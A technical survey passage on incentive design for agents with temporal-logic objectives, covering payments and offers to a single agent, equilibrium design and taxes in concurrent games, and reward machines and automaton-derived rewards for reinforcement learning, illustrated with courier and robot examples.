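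Both algorithms need a list of possible reward functions. A principal that deals with the same agent many times can learn from its responses instead. Zhang and Parkes proposed such a method in 2008 for an interested party with a limited budget. They decided against asking the agent directly, because it may find the questions hard to answer and has no obligation to cooperate.

The interested party has to make offers and observe the policy the agent follows under each, because an unpaid agent's behavior doesn't show how strong its preferences are. For example, an unpaid courier that always rests prefers resting to going, but the difference in reward could be 0.1 or 100.

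The method keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far. Each observed policy adds a set of linear inequalities that a reward function must satisfy for that policy to have been the agent's best under the offers at the time. The interested party picks a remaining reward function under which some affordable offers would produce a better result than any so far, and makes those offers. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the new inequalities exclude that reward function. If it does, the interested party has a better result and from then on considers only reward functions that would allow a further improvement. It stops when none remain.

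The offers must make the predicted policy best by at least a small margin. A wrong prediction therefore also rules out reward functions close to the guess, and Zhang and Parkes prove that the process ends after a bounded number of rounds. The final result is at least as valuable as the best one that affordable offers could secure with that margin. In their experiments, with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the method needed very few rounds. But each round requires solving a mixed-integer program, so computation may limit the method more than the number of offers does.

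In 2009, Zhang and colleagues gave conditions under which the process converges logarithmically for a desired policy fixed in advance. This is fast. For example, a shop might know only that a myopic courier demands between 0 and 4 for going. If it always offers the middle of the remaining range, nine offers are enough to find the demand to within a cent.

The agent in these papers plans ahead on the map. However, like the agent in the 2020 problem, it never refuses an offer in order to get a better one later.

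### Improving offers without learning the rewards

In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a principal that makes offers, observes sample runs, and adjusts the offers in the direction that seems to increase its own payoff. It does this without estimating the agent's rewards.

This needs an agent that responds gradually. A perfectly rational agent refuses every offer below its demand and accepts every offer above it, so a slightly higher offer usually changes nothing and the principal has no slope to follow. Ma and colleagues instead assume that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

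$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action to the agent, including payments, and $\tau$ is a temperature that the principal knows. Low temperatures describe a nearly rational agent. With $\tau=0.1$ and a demand of 1 for a single choice between two actions, the agent accepts an offer of 0.9 about 27% of the time and an offer of 1.1 about 73% of the time.

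The principal needs to know how its own earnings change with the agent's $Q$ values and how those values change with the payments it offers. It can estimate the first from the runs and the frequency of each action in them. For the second, a small increase in the payment for an action raises the agent's value by that increase times the expected discounted number of times the agent will take the action. The principal can estimate these numbers from runs too, so it never needs to know the agent's rewards.

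Ma and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared slope over $T$ updates is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. The proof requires slope estimates that are right on average, but estimating the agent's choice probabilities from the same runs introduces a small bias. In a one-step problem with 20 runs, the estimate of the first slope is 5% too small on average. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

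The slope may also be zero at a poor local optimum. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the agent earns 1 from one action and the principal earns 1 from the other. The principal counts the full offer as its cost, whichever action the agent takes. With $\tau=0.1$, a principal that starts with an offer of 1.5 and adjusts it in small steps settles at about 1.21 and loses 0.32. Offering nothing would give it a payoff of almost 0.

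In the first experiment, the agent moves through a small network and earns 1 at one node, while the principal earns 1 if the agent visits another. Without payments, the principal's expected earnings are 0.152. The principal may offer a payment at a single node, and each unit offered costs it 0.2. If it knows the agent's rewards, it offers about 1.33, which raises its expected earnings to 0.648, or about 0.38 after subtracting the cost of the offer. Without knowing the rewards, it comes close to the same result within 200 updates, whether it uses 20, 100 or 200 runs per update, though its payoff fluctuates more with 20.

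The second experiment used a 6 × 6 grid and gave similar results, but the payoff depended heavily on which actions the principal could pay for. The payoff was about 2.2 when the principal could pay for one action and 3.8 when it could pay for eight others. Choosing these actions well is still an open problem.

Even the smallest sample requires at least 4,000 runs over 200 updates. A navigation service with thousands of similar users might collect that many, but a shop that needs one delivery can't. The principal's objective also counts the size of each offer as a cost, whether or not the agent accepts it, and omits what the principal pays while learning. The payments in the 2020 problem include everything the principal spends to learn the agent's type.

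### One set of offers for many agents

A principal often has to set the same terms for agents with different preferences. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) consider a leader that chooses rewards or other features of an environment before chance determines the follower's preferences and circumstances, such as the weather. The problem is "bilevel" because the leader's optimisation contains the follower's. Examples include a government setting taxes for different households and a principal offering bonuses to a population of agents.

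The leader minimises its average loss over all these cases, so a rare type that is expensive to persuade has little influence on the result. In the 2020 problem, such a type could determine the whole cost.

Like Ma and colleagues, Thoma and colleagues estimate a slope from the followers' runs and assume that followers choose better actions with higher probability. The leader doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the followers use, as long as their policies end up close to optimal. The number of updates needed to bring the slope below $\delta$ grows as $\delta^{-4}$, so halving $\delta$ takes 16 times as many. The guarantee by Ma and colleagues implies the same rate. With exact slopes, halving $\delta$ would take only four times as many updates.

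Thoma and colleagues tested their algorithm on bonuses and tax design. It needed fewer updates than the algorithms they compared it with, and random errors in its slope estimates sometimes helped it escape poor local optima. However, the theory guarantees only that it reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero.

### Payments with a margin of error

A principal that knows the agent's rewards approximately doesn't need to learn them if its offers leave enough room for error. Wu, Ma and colleagues compute such offers in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The principal can add rewards to certain states within a fixed budget and wants the agent to visit those states. The main application is computer security, where a defender sets up fake machines to lure an attacker away from real ones.

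In one of their examples, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or one worth 2. The leader prefers the second goal and can place a reward on the way to it. A reward of 1 makes the two routes equally good, so the leader's success depends on how the follower breaks the tie. A leader with a budget of exactly 1 can do no better. With a budget of 1.5, it can add the full 1.5 and make the second route better by 0.5.

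In general, each follower policy is a best response for a region of possible rewards, and ties occur where regions meet. Wu and colleagues look for the point farthest from the edge inside a region that is best for the leader. They call its distance to the edge the margin and use a mixed-integer program to maximize it.

Such a point protects the leader against three problems:

- If several policies are equally good for the follower, the leader gets its best payoff whichever the follower chooses.
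- If the follower misperceives the added rewards, the leader still gets its best payoff as long as the errors add up to less than the margin.
- If the follower is slightly irrational, the leader loses only a limited share of its payoff.

For irrationality with temperature $\tau$, the guaranteed share of the best payoff is

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b\,(1-\beta)},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $b$ is the difference in value to the follower between its best policy and the next best one without randomisation. This can be a weak guarantee. With four actions, $\beta=0.95$, $b=0.1$ and $\tau=0.001$, it secures only about 45% of the payoff.

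A point with a positive margin exists exactly when the leader can get its best payoff, assuming ties break in its favour, without using its whole budget. If no such point exists, no choice of rewards protects that payoff from ties that break against the leader.

Wu and colleagues compared their solution with an ordinary optimal one in three simulated environments. The table shows the leader's payoff in two cases. In the first, the follower picks the policy that is worst for the leader among those within one millionth of the follower's own optimum. In the second, the follower is slightly irrational, with $\tau=0.01$.

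| Environment | Best payoff | Near-ties: ordinary | Near-ties: robust | Irrational: ordinary | Irrational: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Computer network | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The benefit ranges from almost nothing on the larger grid to more than doubling the payoff in the network. At $\tau=0.1$, the robust solution earns only 0.001 on the larger grid, while a leader that knew the temperature could earn 0.194. The margin on the smaller grid is 0.087, or about 2% of the total reward added, so a small misperception could change the follower's route.

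The leader's payoff doesn't include the cost of the rewards, so the leader can use its entire budget to widen the margin. In the network, the robust solution adds rewards of 4.0 in total, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary one. A fake machine may cost the same however valuable it looks, but a shop has to pay its courier the rewards it offers. A principal that minimises payments therefore has to decide how much the extra protection is worth, since the robust method doesn't determine this.

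### Using these methods for a formula

None of these methods takes a temporal-logic formula as its objective. They require a set of target states or a reward function:

| Method | Objective | Information about the agent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savas and colleagues, exact program | target set at the lowest worst-case payment | list of types | cheapest stationary offers, up to a tolerance |
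| Savas and colleagues, local search | target set at the lowest worst-case payment | list of types | local optimum, if no violations remain |
| Zhang and Parkes | reward, within a budget | policies observed under different offers | best result that offers can secure with a small margin |
| Ma and colleagues | reward minus the cost of offers | sample runs and the temperature | slope close to zero |
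| Thoma and colleagues | average loss over many agents | sample runs | slope close to zero |
| Wu and colleagues | visits to a set of states, within a budget | approximate rewards | best payoff if errors stay within the margin |

For a co-safe formula, the accepting states of the product model serve as the missing target set. The 2020 algorithms then need no other change, and their myopic agent doesn't have to be told the formula. However, the program becomes larger. If the company in Austin wanted the driver to visit one region and then another, the automaton would have two states before acceptance, which would roughly double the number of yes-or-no variables. The exact program had already run out of memory without these extra variables.

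The reward-based methods can give the principal a reward of 1 when the agent enters an accepting state. But discounting changes the objective, because a quick attempt may be worth more than a slower, more reliable one. On the map with two risky roads, delivering directly takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while returning for the back road takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the direct route is worth 0.73 and the back road 0.69, so the principal would pay for the route that is less likely to succeed.

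The agents in the gradient methods also choose every action with nonzero probability. A courier like this will sometimes deliver directly however much the shop pays, so its chance of success stays below 0.95. The principal would have to accept a lower probability of success or weigh that probability against the payments.

Learning on the product model may be easier than one would expect from its size, because the agent's intrinsic rewards depend only on the original state. The automaton therefore adds states but no unknown rewards. In the method of Zhang and Parkes, the interested party could require the rewards to be equal in all copies of a state, so behaviour in any copy would help to identify them. But an agent that plans ahead would need to know how its progress affects the offers.

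The product model also solves a problem with robust offers. Wu and colleagues show that the protection these offers give can fail when the leader pays in one state but cares about another. In their example, two equally long routes lead to the paid state, and the follower has no reason to prefer the one that passes through the state the leader cares about. A shop that wants ◇(p ∧ ◇c) but pays on arrival at the customer has the same problem if a back road bypasses the pick-up point. On the product model, the shop can restrict payment to arrivals in the accepting state, which the courier reaches only after visiting the pick-up point. The shop then pays in the same states it wants the courier to reach, as the basic guarantee requires.

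## Incentives for several agents at once

A courier who works alone responds only to the shop's offers. If a parcel takes two couriers to carry, each courier's best action also depends on what the other does. The principal then has to shape an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

### Two couriers and a heavy parcel

A concurrent game models agents that act at the same time. It has finitely many labelled states, and at every step each agent chooses an action. Together these actions determine the next state, with no element of chance. An agent's strategy is a finite-state machine that determines the agent's next action from what all the agents have done so far. Once each agent $i$ has a strategy $\sigma_i$, the game produces a single run.

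Some agents in these games have a temporal-logic goal of their own, such as never crashing. Others want the highest long-run average reward, called the mean payoff:

$$\mathrm{pay}_i=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}w_i(S_t).$$

Here $w_i(s)$ is what agent $i$ earns in state $s$, and "lim inf" is the lowest level that the average keeps returning to. A combination of strategies $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if

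$$\mathrm{pay}_i(\sigma)\ \ge\ \mathrm{pay}_i(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every other strategy } \sigma_i',$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the other agents.

Suppose two couriers each earn 1 per step at the rest area and 0 at the customer. If both choose "go", they reach the customer on the next step and return to the rest area on the step after that. If only one chooses "go", the parcel doesn't move and both stay at the rest area. The shop wants deliveries again and again, written □◇c, where c means that the couriers are at the customer. Without payments it gets none in the long run, because a courier that always rests averages 1 per step, while one that delivers as often as possible averages ½.

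### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, study a principal that can add rewards to such a game. For each agent $i$ and state $s$, it chooses a whole number $\kappa_i(s)\ge 0$ that the agent earns on top of $w_i(s)$. The total must stay within a budget $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{cost}(\kappa)=\sum_i\sum_s\kappa_i(s)\ \le\ \beta.$$

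The principal can aim for weak or strong implementation. Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium of the new game to satisfy the formula. Strong implementation requires that the new game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium satisfies the formula.

With a budget of 4, the shop can add 2 for each courier at the customer. If each courier either always goes or always rests, their mean payoffs are:

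| | Second courier goes | Second courier rests |
|---|---|---|
| First courier goes | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| First courier rests | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Always going together is an equilibrium, because a courier that rested instead would earn 1 rather than 1.5. Always resting together is also an equilibrium, because a courier that went alone would still earn 1. The shop has therefore achieved the weak aim but not the strong one.

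A larger budget wouldn't help. The rewards depend only on the state, and neither courier can change the state while the other rests, so both resting forever is an equilibrium under any rewards of this kind.

Rewards can remove a bad equilibrium when each agent can reach the better outcome alone. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) describes two robots that each shuttle between two opposite corners of a six-square grid. A robot loses 1 with every move and gains 3 whenever it reaches its next corner. The fastest trip takes two moves and passes through one of two middle squares, so each robot earns −1, 2, −1 and 2 on a round trip, an average of ½ per move.

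The designer wants the robots to share a square only finitely often. They satisfy this if they use different middle squares. If they use the same one at the same time, they collide on every trip but still average ½, so neither has a reason to change. Without added rewards, the designer therefore achieves the weak aim but not the strong one.

The designer can solve this by adding 1 to each arrival of the first robot through one middle square, and 1 to each arrival of the second robot through the other. Each robot can now average 1 by keeping to its own square, whatever the other robot does, and earns less if it regularly uses the other square. This argument holds only for strategies with finite memory. A robot with unlimited memory could keep taking the wrong square, but ever more rarely, without lowering its average, and the collisions would never stop.

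### Why a restricted logic makes the problem easier

Gutierrez and colleagues use punishment values to decide whether a run can come from an equilibrium. An agent's punishment value in a state is the most it can secure from there if all the others work against it. For each of the two couriers it is 1, because either can refuse to carry the parcel. A run can come from an equilibrium if no agent could secure more after deviating than it gets by following the run. In that equilibrium, the agents follow the run, and if one deviates, the others punish it forever.

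The algorithm for weak implementation guesses a reward scheme and the punishments, removes every joint action from which some agent could profitably deviate, and searches what remains for a run that satisfies the formula and gives each agent a high enough payoff. With full LTL, finding this run is PSPACE-complete. The strong version is also PSPACE-complete, because an algorithm can try the reward schemes one at a time, reusing the same memory.

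The search is easier for GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

$$(\Box\Diamond\psi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond\psi_m)\ \to\ (\Box\Diamond\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond\varphi_n),$$

where each $\psi$ and $\varphi$ describes a single state. An example is "if parcels keep coming in, the couriers keep delivering". Whether a run satisfies such a formula depends only on which states it visits infinitely often, so the algorithm just has to find a suitable cycle. A linear program can do this in polynomial time. Like the linear programs for a single agent, it works with counts and balances entries into each state against exits. It adds two constraints:

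- Each agent's total reward, minus its punishment value for every step, is at least 0.
- The cycle visits the states that the formula requires, or avoids those that would trigger the requirement.

The cycle from the rest area to the customer and back gives each courier a total of (1 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 1, so it passes. The cycle that stays at the rest area gives each courier 1 − 1 = 0 and also passes, which reveals the bad equilibrium. As printed, the program could also accept two separate cycles that no single run can combine. It should therefore be applied separately to each part of the game in which every state can be reached from every other.

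With GR(1), weak implementation is NP-complete. Strong implementation is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains questions of the form "Is there a choice that works against every reply?" Here the choice is the reward scheme and the replies are the possible equilibria. To confirm that a scheme works, the principal has to rule out every bad run, so finding one good run is no longer enough.

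The later paper also lets the principal care about the agents' welfare. If each move reduces the second robot's payoff by 2 instead of 1, its average payoff in equilibrium is −½. If payoffs represent energy, the robot will eventually stop. The principal can then require that the worst-off agent earn at least some minimum, such as 0. Gutierrez and colleagues report that this leaves the complexity classes unchanged. However, their definition requires the minimum in every equilibrium, while their proofs require it in only one, so the NP result for weak implementation may not hold for the problem they define.

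### Taxes on joint actions

The shop could do better if it responded to what each courier does as well as to where the couriers are. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) considers a principal that taxes joint actions. A static scheme sets a fixed tax for each agent, state and combination of actions. Each agent has an LTL goal and also wants a low average cost, but the goal always comes first, so no tax, however high, will make an agent give it up.

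An agent that can switch from missing its goal to achieving it will do so under every tax scheme. Taxes can therefore remove equilibria but cannot create any that would not exist in a game without costs. If the principal's specification conflicts with goals the agents will not give up, no tax scheme can resolve the conflict.

The two couriers have no such goals, so taxes can influence them freely. Suppose the shop charges a courier 2 whenever it rests at the rest area. A courier that always goes then averages at least ½, whatever the other does, because at worst it spends every second step at the customer. If deliveries eventually stop, at each later step at least one courier rests, so one of the two rests at least half the time. That courier averages 0 or less and would do better by always going. Every equilibrium therefore satisfies □◇c, and both couriers always going is one of them.

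The tax succeeds where the added rewards failed because a courier that goes alone changes the joint action but not the state. If both couriers always go, they never pay the tax, and the shop spends nothing. Each courier then averages ½, down from 1 before the shop intervened.

A shop that can only pay could create the same incentives by paying 2 for going and another 2 at the customer, which makes every payoff 2 higher than in the taxed game. The shop would have to pay the two couriers a total of 4 at every step forever. Paying only for going would cost less, but it would leave a bad equilibrium in which the couriers take turns going alone and collect the bonus without delivering.

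Hyland and colleagues show that deciding whether taxes can make some equilibrium satisfy the formula is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time $2^{2^{p(n)}}$, where $p(n)$ is a polynomial in the input size $n$. The difficulty comes from the agents' LTL goals, since with such goals even deciding whether a game without costs has an equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete.

Their method for this weaker aim is to tax joint actions until they all cost the same. For the couriers, this means a tax of 1 per step at the rest area, which makes resting and delivering equally good. Delivering is then an equilibrium, but so is every other combination of strategies. A principal that asks only for some good equilibrium to exist may therefore end up with agents that are indifferent between delivering and resting.

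To make every equilibrium good, the principal has to remove the bad ones. Hyland and colleagues give an exact test for whether this is possible when the set of bad strategy combinations is finite. First, in each combination, some agent must have a deviation that changes the run without giving up a goal the agent currently achieves. Second, the principal must be able to choose which deviations to make profitable without creating a cycle of runs for any one agent, because that agent would then have to prefer a run to itself. With unlimited strategies, the set of bad combinations is usually infinite. The general problem is 2EXPTIME-hard, but Hyland and colleagues leave open exactly how hard it is.

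### Taxes that remember

A dynamic tax can depend on the whole history. In this model it is a finite-state machine that reads the agents' actions and sets the taxes for each step, much as the automaton in the product model determines which payments apply.

Suppose the couriers must never enter a laboratory, □¬lab, but one visit would be convenient. A static tax of a million per visit doesn't deter them from visiting once, because a single payment spread over an infinite run adds nothing to the average cost. A dynamic tax can charge 2 at every step after the first visit, which raises the average by 2. Hyland and colleagues use this effect to prove that dynamic taxes are strictly more powerful than static ones. In their example, a dynamic scheme makes every equilibrium avoid two forbidden states, and no static scheme can. Static taxes are enough if the aim is only for some equilibrium to satisfy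 the objective.

Part of this advantage comes from how the agents evaluate a run. An agent that plans a few steps at a time, as in the single-agent theory, would notice a fixed tax immediately. The permanent tax is also a drastic response to a mistake. Agents in this model never make mistakes, but a real courier might enter the laboratory by accident. It would then have no reason to stay out afterwards, because the tax would be the same at every later step.

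Incentives that depend on history can also help the principal divide a burden among agents. *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two firms that discharge waste water into a river. A firm gets 0.4 per step if it discharges untreated water and 0.2 if it treats the water first. The river gets dirtier if both discharge untreated water, stays the same if one does and recovers if neither does. Only one firm needs to treat its water at each step to keep a clean river clean. A static tax either always burdens the same firm or makes both treat their water when one would be enough. A dynamic tax can make them take turns. The example's utility measure doesn't reflect the benefit of taking turns, because it scores each firm by its worst step, but an average would.

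### Goals that come in degrees

The 2024 paper replaces the strict ranking of goals above costs with a single score. Each agent maximises the value of a formula in LTL[F], a version of LTL whose formulas take values from −1 to 1 instead of being true or false. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, as in signal temporal logic. Designers can add other functions, for example to subtract a tax from a profit. The principal's objective is also an LTL[F] formula, whose value must be at least a threshold $c$.

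The principal influences the agents by setting the values of certain variables, which may stand for taxes, subsidies or anything else it controls. The possible values are spaced in fixed increments, as interest rates are, so that the principal has a finite number of options at each step.

Hyland and colleagues solve the problem by turning the principal into an extra player that sets the incentives before the agents move. They then express the question in a logic that can quantify over strategies. Checking a scheme that someone has already proposed is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether the scheme is static or dynamic. Finding one can be harder:

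| Model | Some equilibrium satisfies the objective | Every equilibrium does |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and colleagues, LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Gutierrez and colleagues, GR(1) | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Hyland and colleagues, taxes | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, upper bound open |
| Hyland and colleagues, static incentives | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
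| Hyland and colleagues, dynamic incentives | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

The last entry is higher for the same reason as the $\Sigma_2^P$ result. Finding a scheme that has a good equilibrium takes a single search for the scheme and the equilibrium together. Requiring every equilibrium under the scheme to be good introduces an alternation between "there is" and "every", and in this logic each alternation adds an exponential to the running time. Static schemes avoid the increase because there are few enough of them to check one by one.

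The double exponential in the checking problem applies only to the size of the formulas, which Hyland and colleagues expect to be small in most applications. A regulator with short objectives and a large model may therefore face an easier problem than the table suggests. The paper reports no experiments that test this.

### How this differs from paying one agent

| | Single-agent theory | Equilibrium design | Taxes and graded goals |
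|---|---|---|---|
| What the principal changes | payment for an action in a state | reward for an agent in a state | taxes on joint actions, or values of chosen variables |
| Cost to the principal | expected payment, minimised | sum of all rewards in the scheme, kept within a budget | not counted |
| Behaviour it plans for | the agent's best plan, with ties broken against the principal | some equilibrium or every equilibrium | some equilibrium or every equilibrium |

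The budget in equilibrium design counts the rewards added across all states and agents, regardless of how often the agents visit those states. The scheme that adds 2 for each courier at the customer therefore costs 4, but the shop pays 4 on every delivery, so its total bill is infinite. A reward in a state that the agents never visit also counts toward the budget, even though the shop never pays it. This measure suits a designer with a fixed stock of something to install, such as charging points.

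A principal can also look for the smallest sufficient budget. For the couriers and the weak aim, it is 2, because adding 1 for each courier at the customer makes delivering and resting equally good, which is enough for an equilibrium. For GR(1) formulas, Gutierrez and colleagues show that finding the smallest budget is as hard as computing the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour. The 2024 paper leaves minimising the changes to the game for future work.

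Weak implementation is much more optimistic than the single-agent theory, in which the designer pays an extra $\varepsilon$ to rule out ties. The good equilibrium still counts as a success, even if the couriers are indifferent. Strong implementation is pessimistic, like the single-agent theory, but a small bonus may no longer be enough to achieve it.

### Whether the agents reach the intended equilibrium

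Describing an equilibrium doesn't explain how the agents come to choose its strategies. Hyland and colleagues illustrate this problem with two robots that can pick apples and carry them to a basket. The robots' only goal is never to crash, and their actions have no cost. There are infinitely many equilibria, including some in which no apple reaches the basket, and the robots have no particular reason to choose a useful one.

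The principal could announce the equilibrium it wants. Each agent that expects the others to follow the announcement then does best by following it too. This would probably work for the couriers with an added reward of 2 at the customer, because a courier that goes alone loses nothing. If it lost something by going alone, it would have to trust the other courier to turn up, and resting would be safer.

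The tax paper's solution is to remove every equilibrium that fails the specification. This protects the principal if the agents settle on an equilibrium, but they may not settle on one. Suppose the couriers can meet at either of two doors and both earn more when they meet. Meeting at either door is an equilibrium. Even if the shop is happy with both, one courier may wait at the north door while the other waits at the south door.

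Some equilibria also depend on threats. The test based on punishment values assumes that agents will punish a deviator forever, even if doing so hurts them too. As in a reverse Stackelberg game, an agent may not believe such a threat, so a principal that has secured only one good equilibrium should check whether that equilibrium depends on threats of this kind.

The 2024 results also cover stricter kinds of equilibrium. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best whatever the others do, so it doesn't have to predict them. This would answer the objection, but such strategies are rare in repeated games. For example, always going isn't dominant for either courier, because the other might go only after its partner has rested once.

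An $m$-resilient equilibrium is one in which no group of up to $m$ agents can benefit any of its members by deviating together. With the added reward of 2, always resting is not 2-resilient, because the two couriers could agree to go and both earn 1.5 instead of 1. Neither can average more than 1.5, so they keep delivering in every 2-resilient equilibrium, and the shop achieves the strong aim that was impossible with ordinary equilibria. This assumes that the couriers can make agreements, but such agreements can also work against the shop. If it paid them 2 for going and nothing on arrival, they could agree to take turns going alone and each earn 2 per step, compared with 1.5 for delivering.

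## Giving a learning system a reward that stands for the formula

So far the shop has had to pay the courier enough to outweigh the courier's own preferences. A delivery robot that the shop trains instead has no preferences until the designer supplies a reward. That reward is a number in a program, so nobody has to keep it small. The designer has to choose rewards that the robot can maximise only by satisfying the formula, usually without knowing how likely each action is to succeed.

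The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and shifts towards actions with a higher expected total $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

### Why rewarding places is not enough

Suppose the robot has to collect a parcel and then deliver it, written ◇(p ∧ ◇c), but snow has closed the road from the pick-up point to the customer. The robot must go to the pick-up point, return to the rest area and take the back road, so at the rest area it must choose "go" on the first visit and "back road" on the second.

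If rewards depend only on the current place and action, the robot can earn the same future reward from the rest area on both visits. Whenever the back road is the best choice on the second visit, it is therefore also a best choice on the first. No choice of rewards can make doing the job the robot's only best plan, because if the job earns the maximum, driving straight to the customer without the parcel earns just as much. A large reward for reaching the pick-up point can make the job earn more than driving straight to the customer, but then returning to the pick-up point forever earns even more.

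*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a warehouse robot that has to "do A, then B". The reward for such a task depends on the history, which standard reinforcement learning cannot handle directly. The difficulty is resolved by letting the robot observe its state in the product model, which includes the automaton state. This gives the robot information about the formula, which creates no conflict if the robot has no aims of its own.

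### Reward machines and restraining bolts

In the version of a reward machine that Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define for labelled environments, a rule $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ gives the reward for reading label $\ell$ in machine state $u$. The courier's automaton therefore needs only one extra column:

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
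|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (no parcel yet) | p | $q_1$ | 0 |
| $q_1$ (parcel collected) | c | $q_2$ | 1 |
| any | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The robot receives a single reward of 1 when it completes the task. If it does so at step $T$, its discounted total is $\gamma^T$, so the expected total approaches the probability of success as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A designer can also build a reward machine by hand, rather than from a formula, and can give partial credit. A reward of 0.2 for moving from $q_0$ to $q_1$ would encourage the robot to collect the parcel even before it has ever made a delivery. The robot could receive this reward only once, because the machine never returns to $q_0$. But partial credit can change which policy is best, for example if the safest route to the pick-up point makes delivery less likely.

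In 2019, De Giacomo and co-authors proposed restraining bolts, whose formulas refer to features of the world that the robot may not observe. For the courier, a scanner at the pick-up point could register the parcel while the robot senses only its position. A computer connected to the scanner would run the automaton and send the robot the current automaton state and the reward. The robot needs no scanner, but without the automaton state it would again be unable to distinguish the two visits to the rest area.

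Both approaches leave the robot with little to learn from at first, because it earns nothing until it completes the whole task. A technique called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) helps by using the known automaton to work out what the same step would have led to from every automaton state, and adding these imagined experiences to the training data. For example, if the robot takes the back road without the parcel and earns nothing, the program can add an experience in which the same trip from $q_1$ earns 1.

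### Rewards for endless tasks

A formula such as □◇c is never finished, so the designer has no final step to reward. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, took the rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has one or more pairs $(G_i,B_i)$ of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. For each pair, the reward in a product state $(s,q)$ is

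$$
W_i(s,q)=
\begin{cases}
w_G>0 & \text{if } q\in G_i,\\
w_B<0 & \text{if } q\in B_i,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The designer trains one policy for each pair and checks which of them satisfies the formula. Sadigh and colleagues state a theorem for the case where some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. For at least one pair, the learner will then find such a policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. For cases where no policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, they offer only simulations, including one of a traffic network, in which the method found reasonable strategies.

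The large penalty can backfire in that case. Suppose the robot should visit the customer infinitely often and break down only finitely often (□◇c ∧ ◇□¬b), but the only road ends in a permanent breakdown one time in ten. With a reward of 1 per step at the customer and a penalty of 10 per step when broken down, setting out earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per step in the long run. Resting earns 0, so the robot rests forever and satisfies the formula with probability 0 instead of 0.9.

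According to later work that Kalagarla and colleagues cite, the method may also miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if the automaton has several pairs, or if the robot can stay forever in a set of states that violates the formula. For example, suppose chance takes the robot to a northern or a southern town, and it has to settle at the depot there, ◇□n ∨ ◇□s. The automaton has one pair for each depot. Under the rewards for the northern pair, every place in the south carries the same penalty, so a robot that lands in the south has no reason to settle. The rewards for the southern pair have the same flaw in the north. Neither reward function reliably produces the policy of settling in whichever town the robot reaches, so the theorem needs a further condition.

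Limit-deterministic Büchi automata have neither problem. They have no second set to avoid, so the designer needs only one reward function and no penalties. In the two-town example, the robot takes an extra action that commits it to a depot after determining its location, then earns rewards for staying there.

A reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state would still be wrong, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 and then visits at every step would earn more than one that always succeeds but visits at every second step, although only success matters for □◇c. Bozkurt and co-authors solved this in 2020 with two discount factors. A step in an accepting state earns $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_B$. Any other step earns nothing and discounts by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. With $\gamma$ practically equal to 1, a run with $k$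 visits earns

$$(1-\gamma_B)\,(1+\gamma_B+\dots+\gamma_B^{\,k-1})=1-\gamma_B^{\,k}.$$

A run with infinitely many visits receives a total of 1, however far apart the visits are. A run with ten visits and then no more violates the formula but still receives 0.65 if $\gamma_B=0.9$, compared with 0.01 if $\gamma_B=0.999$. The expected total therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as both factors approach 1 in the right proportion.

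### When the discount factor is too low

Suppose the robot must serve a customer again and again, □◇c, and can stay with the customer once it arrives. A short road takes one step but destroys the robot one time in ten. A safe road takes eleven steps and always works. Under the scheme with two discount factors, the short road is worth $0.9\,\gamma$ and the safe road $\gamma^{11}$:

| $\gamma$ | Short road | Safe road | Robot's choice |
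|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.569 | short road |
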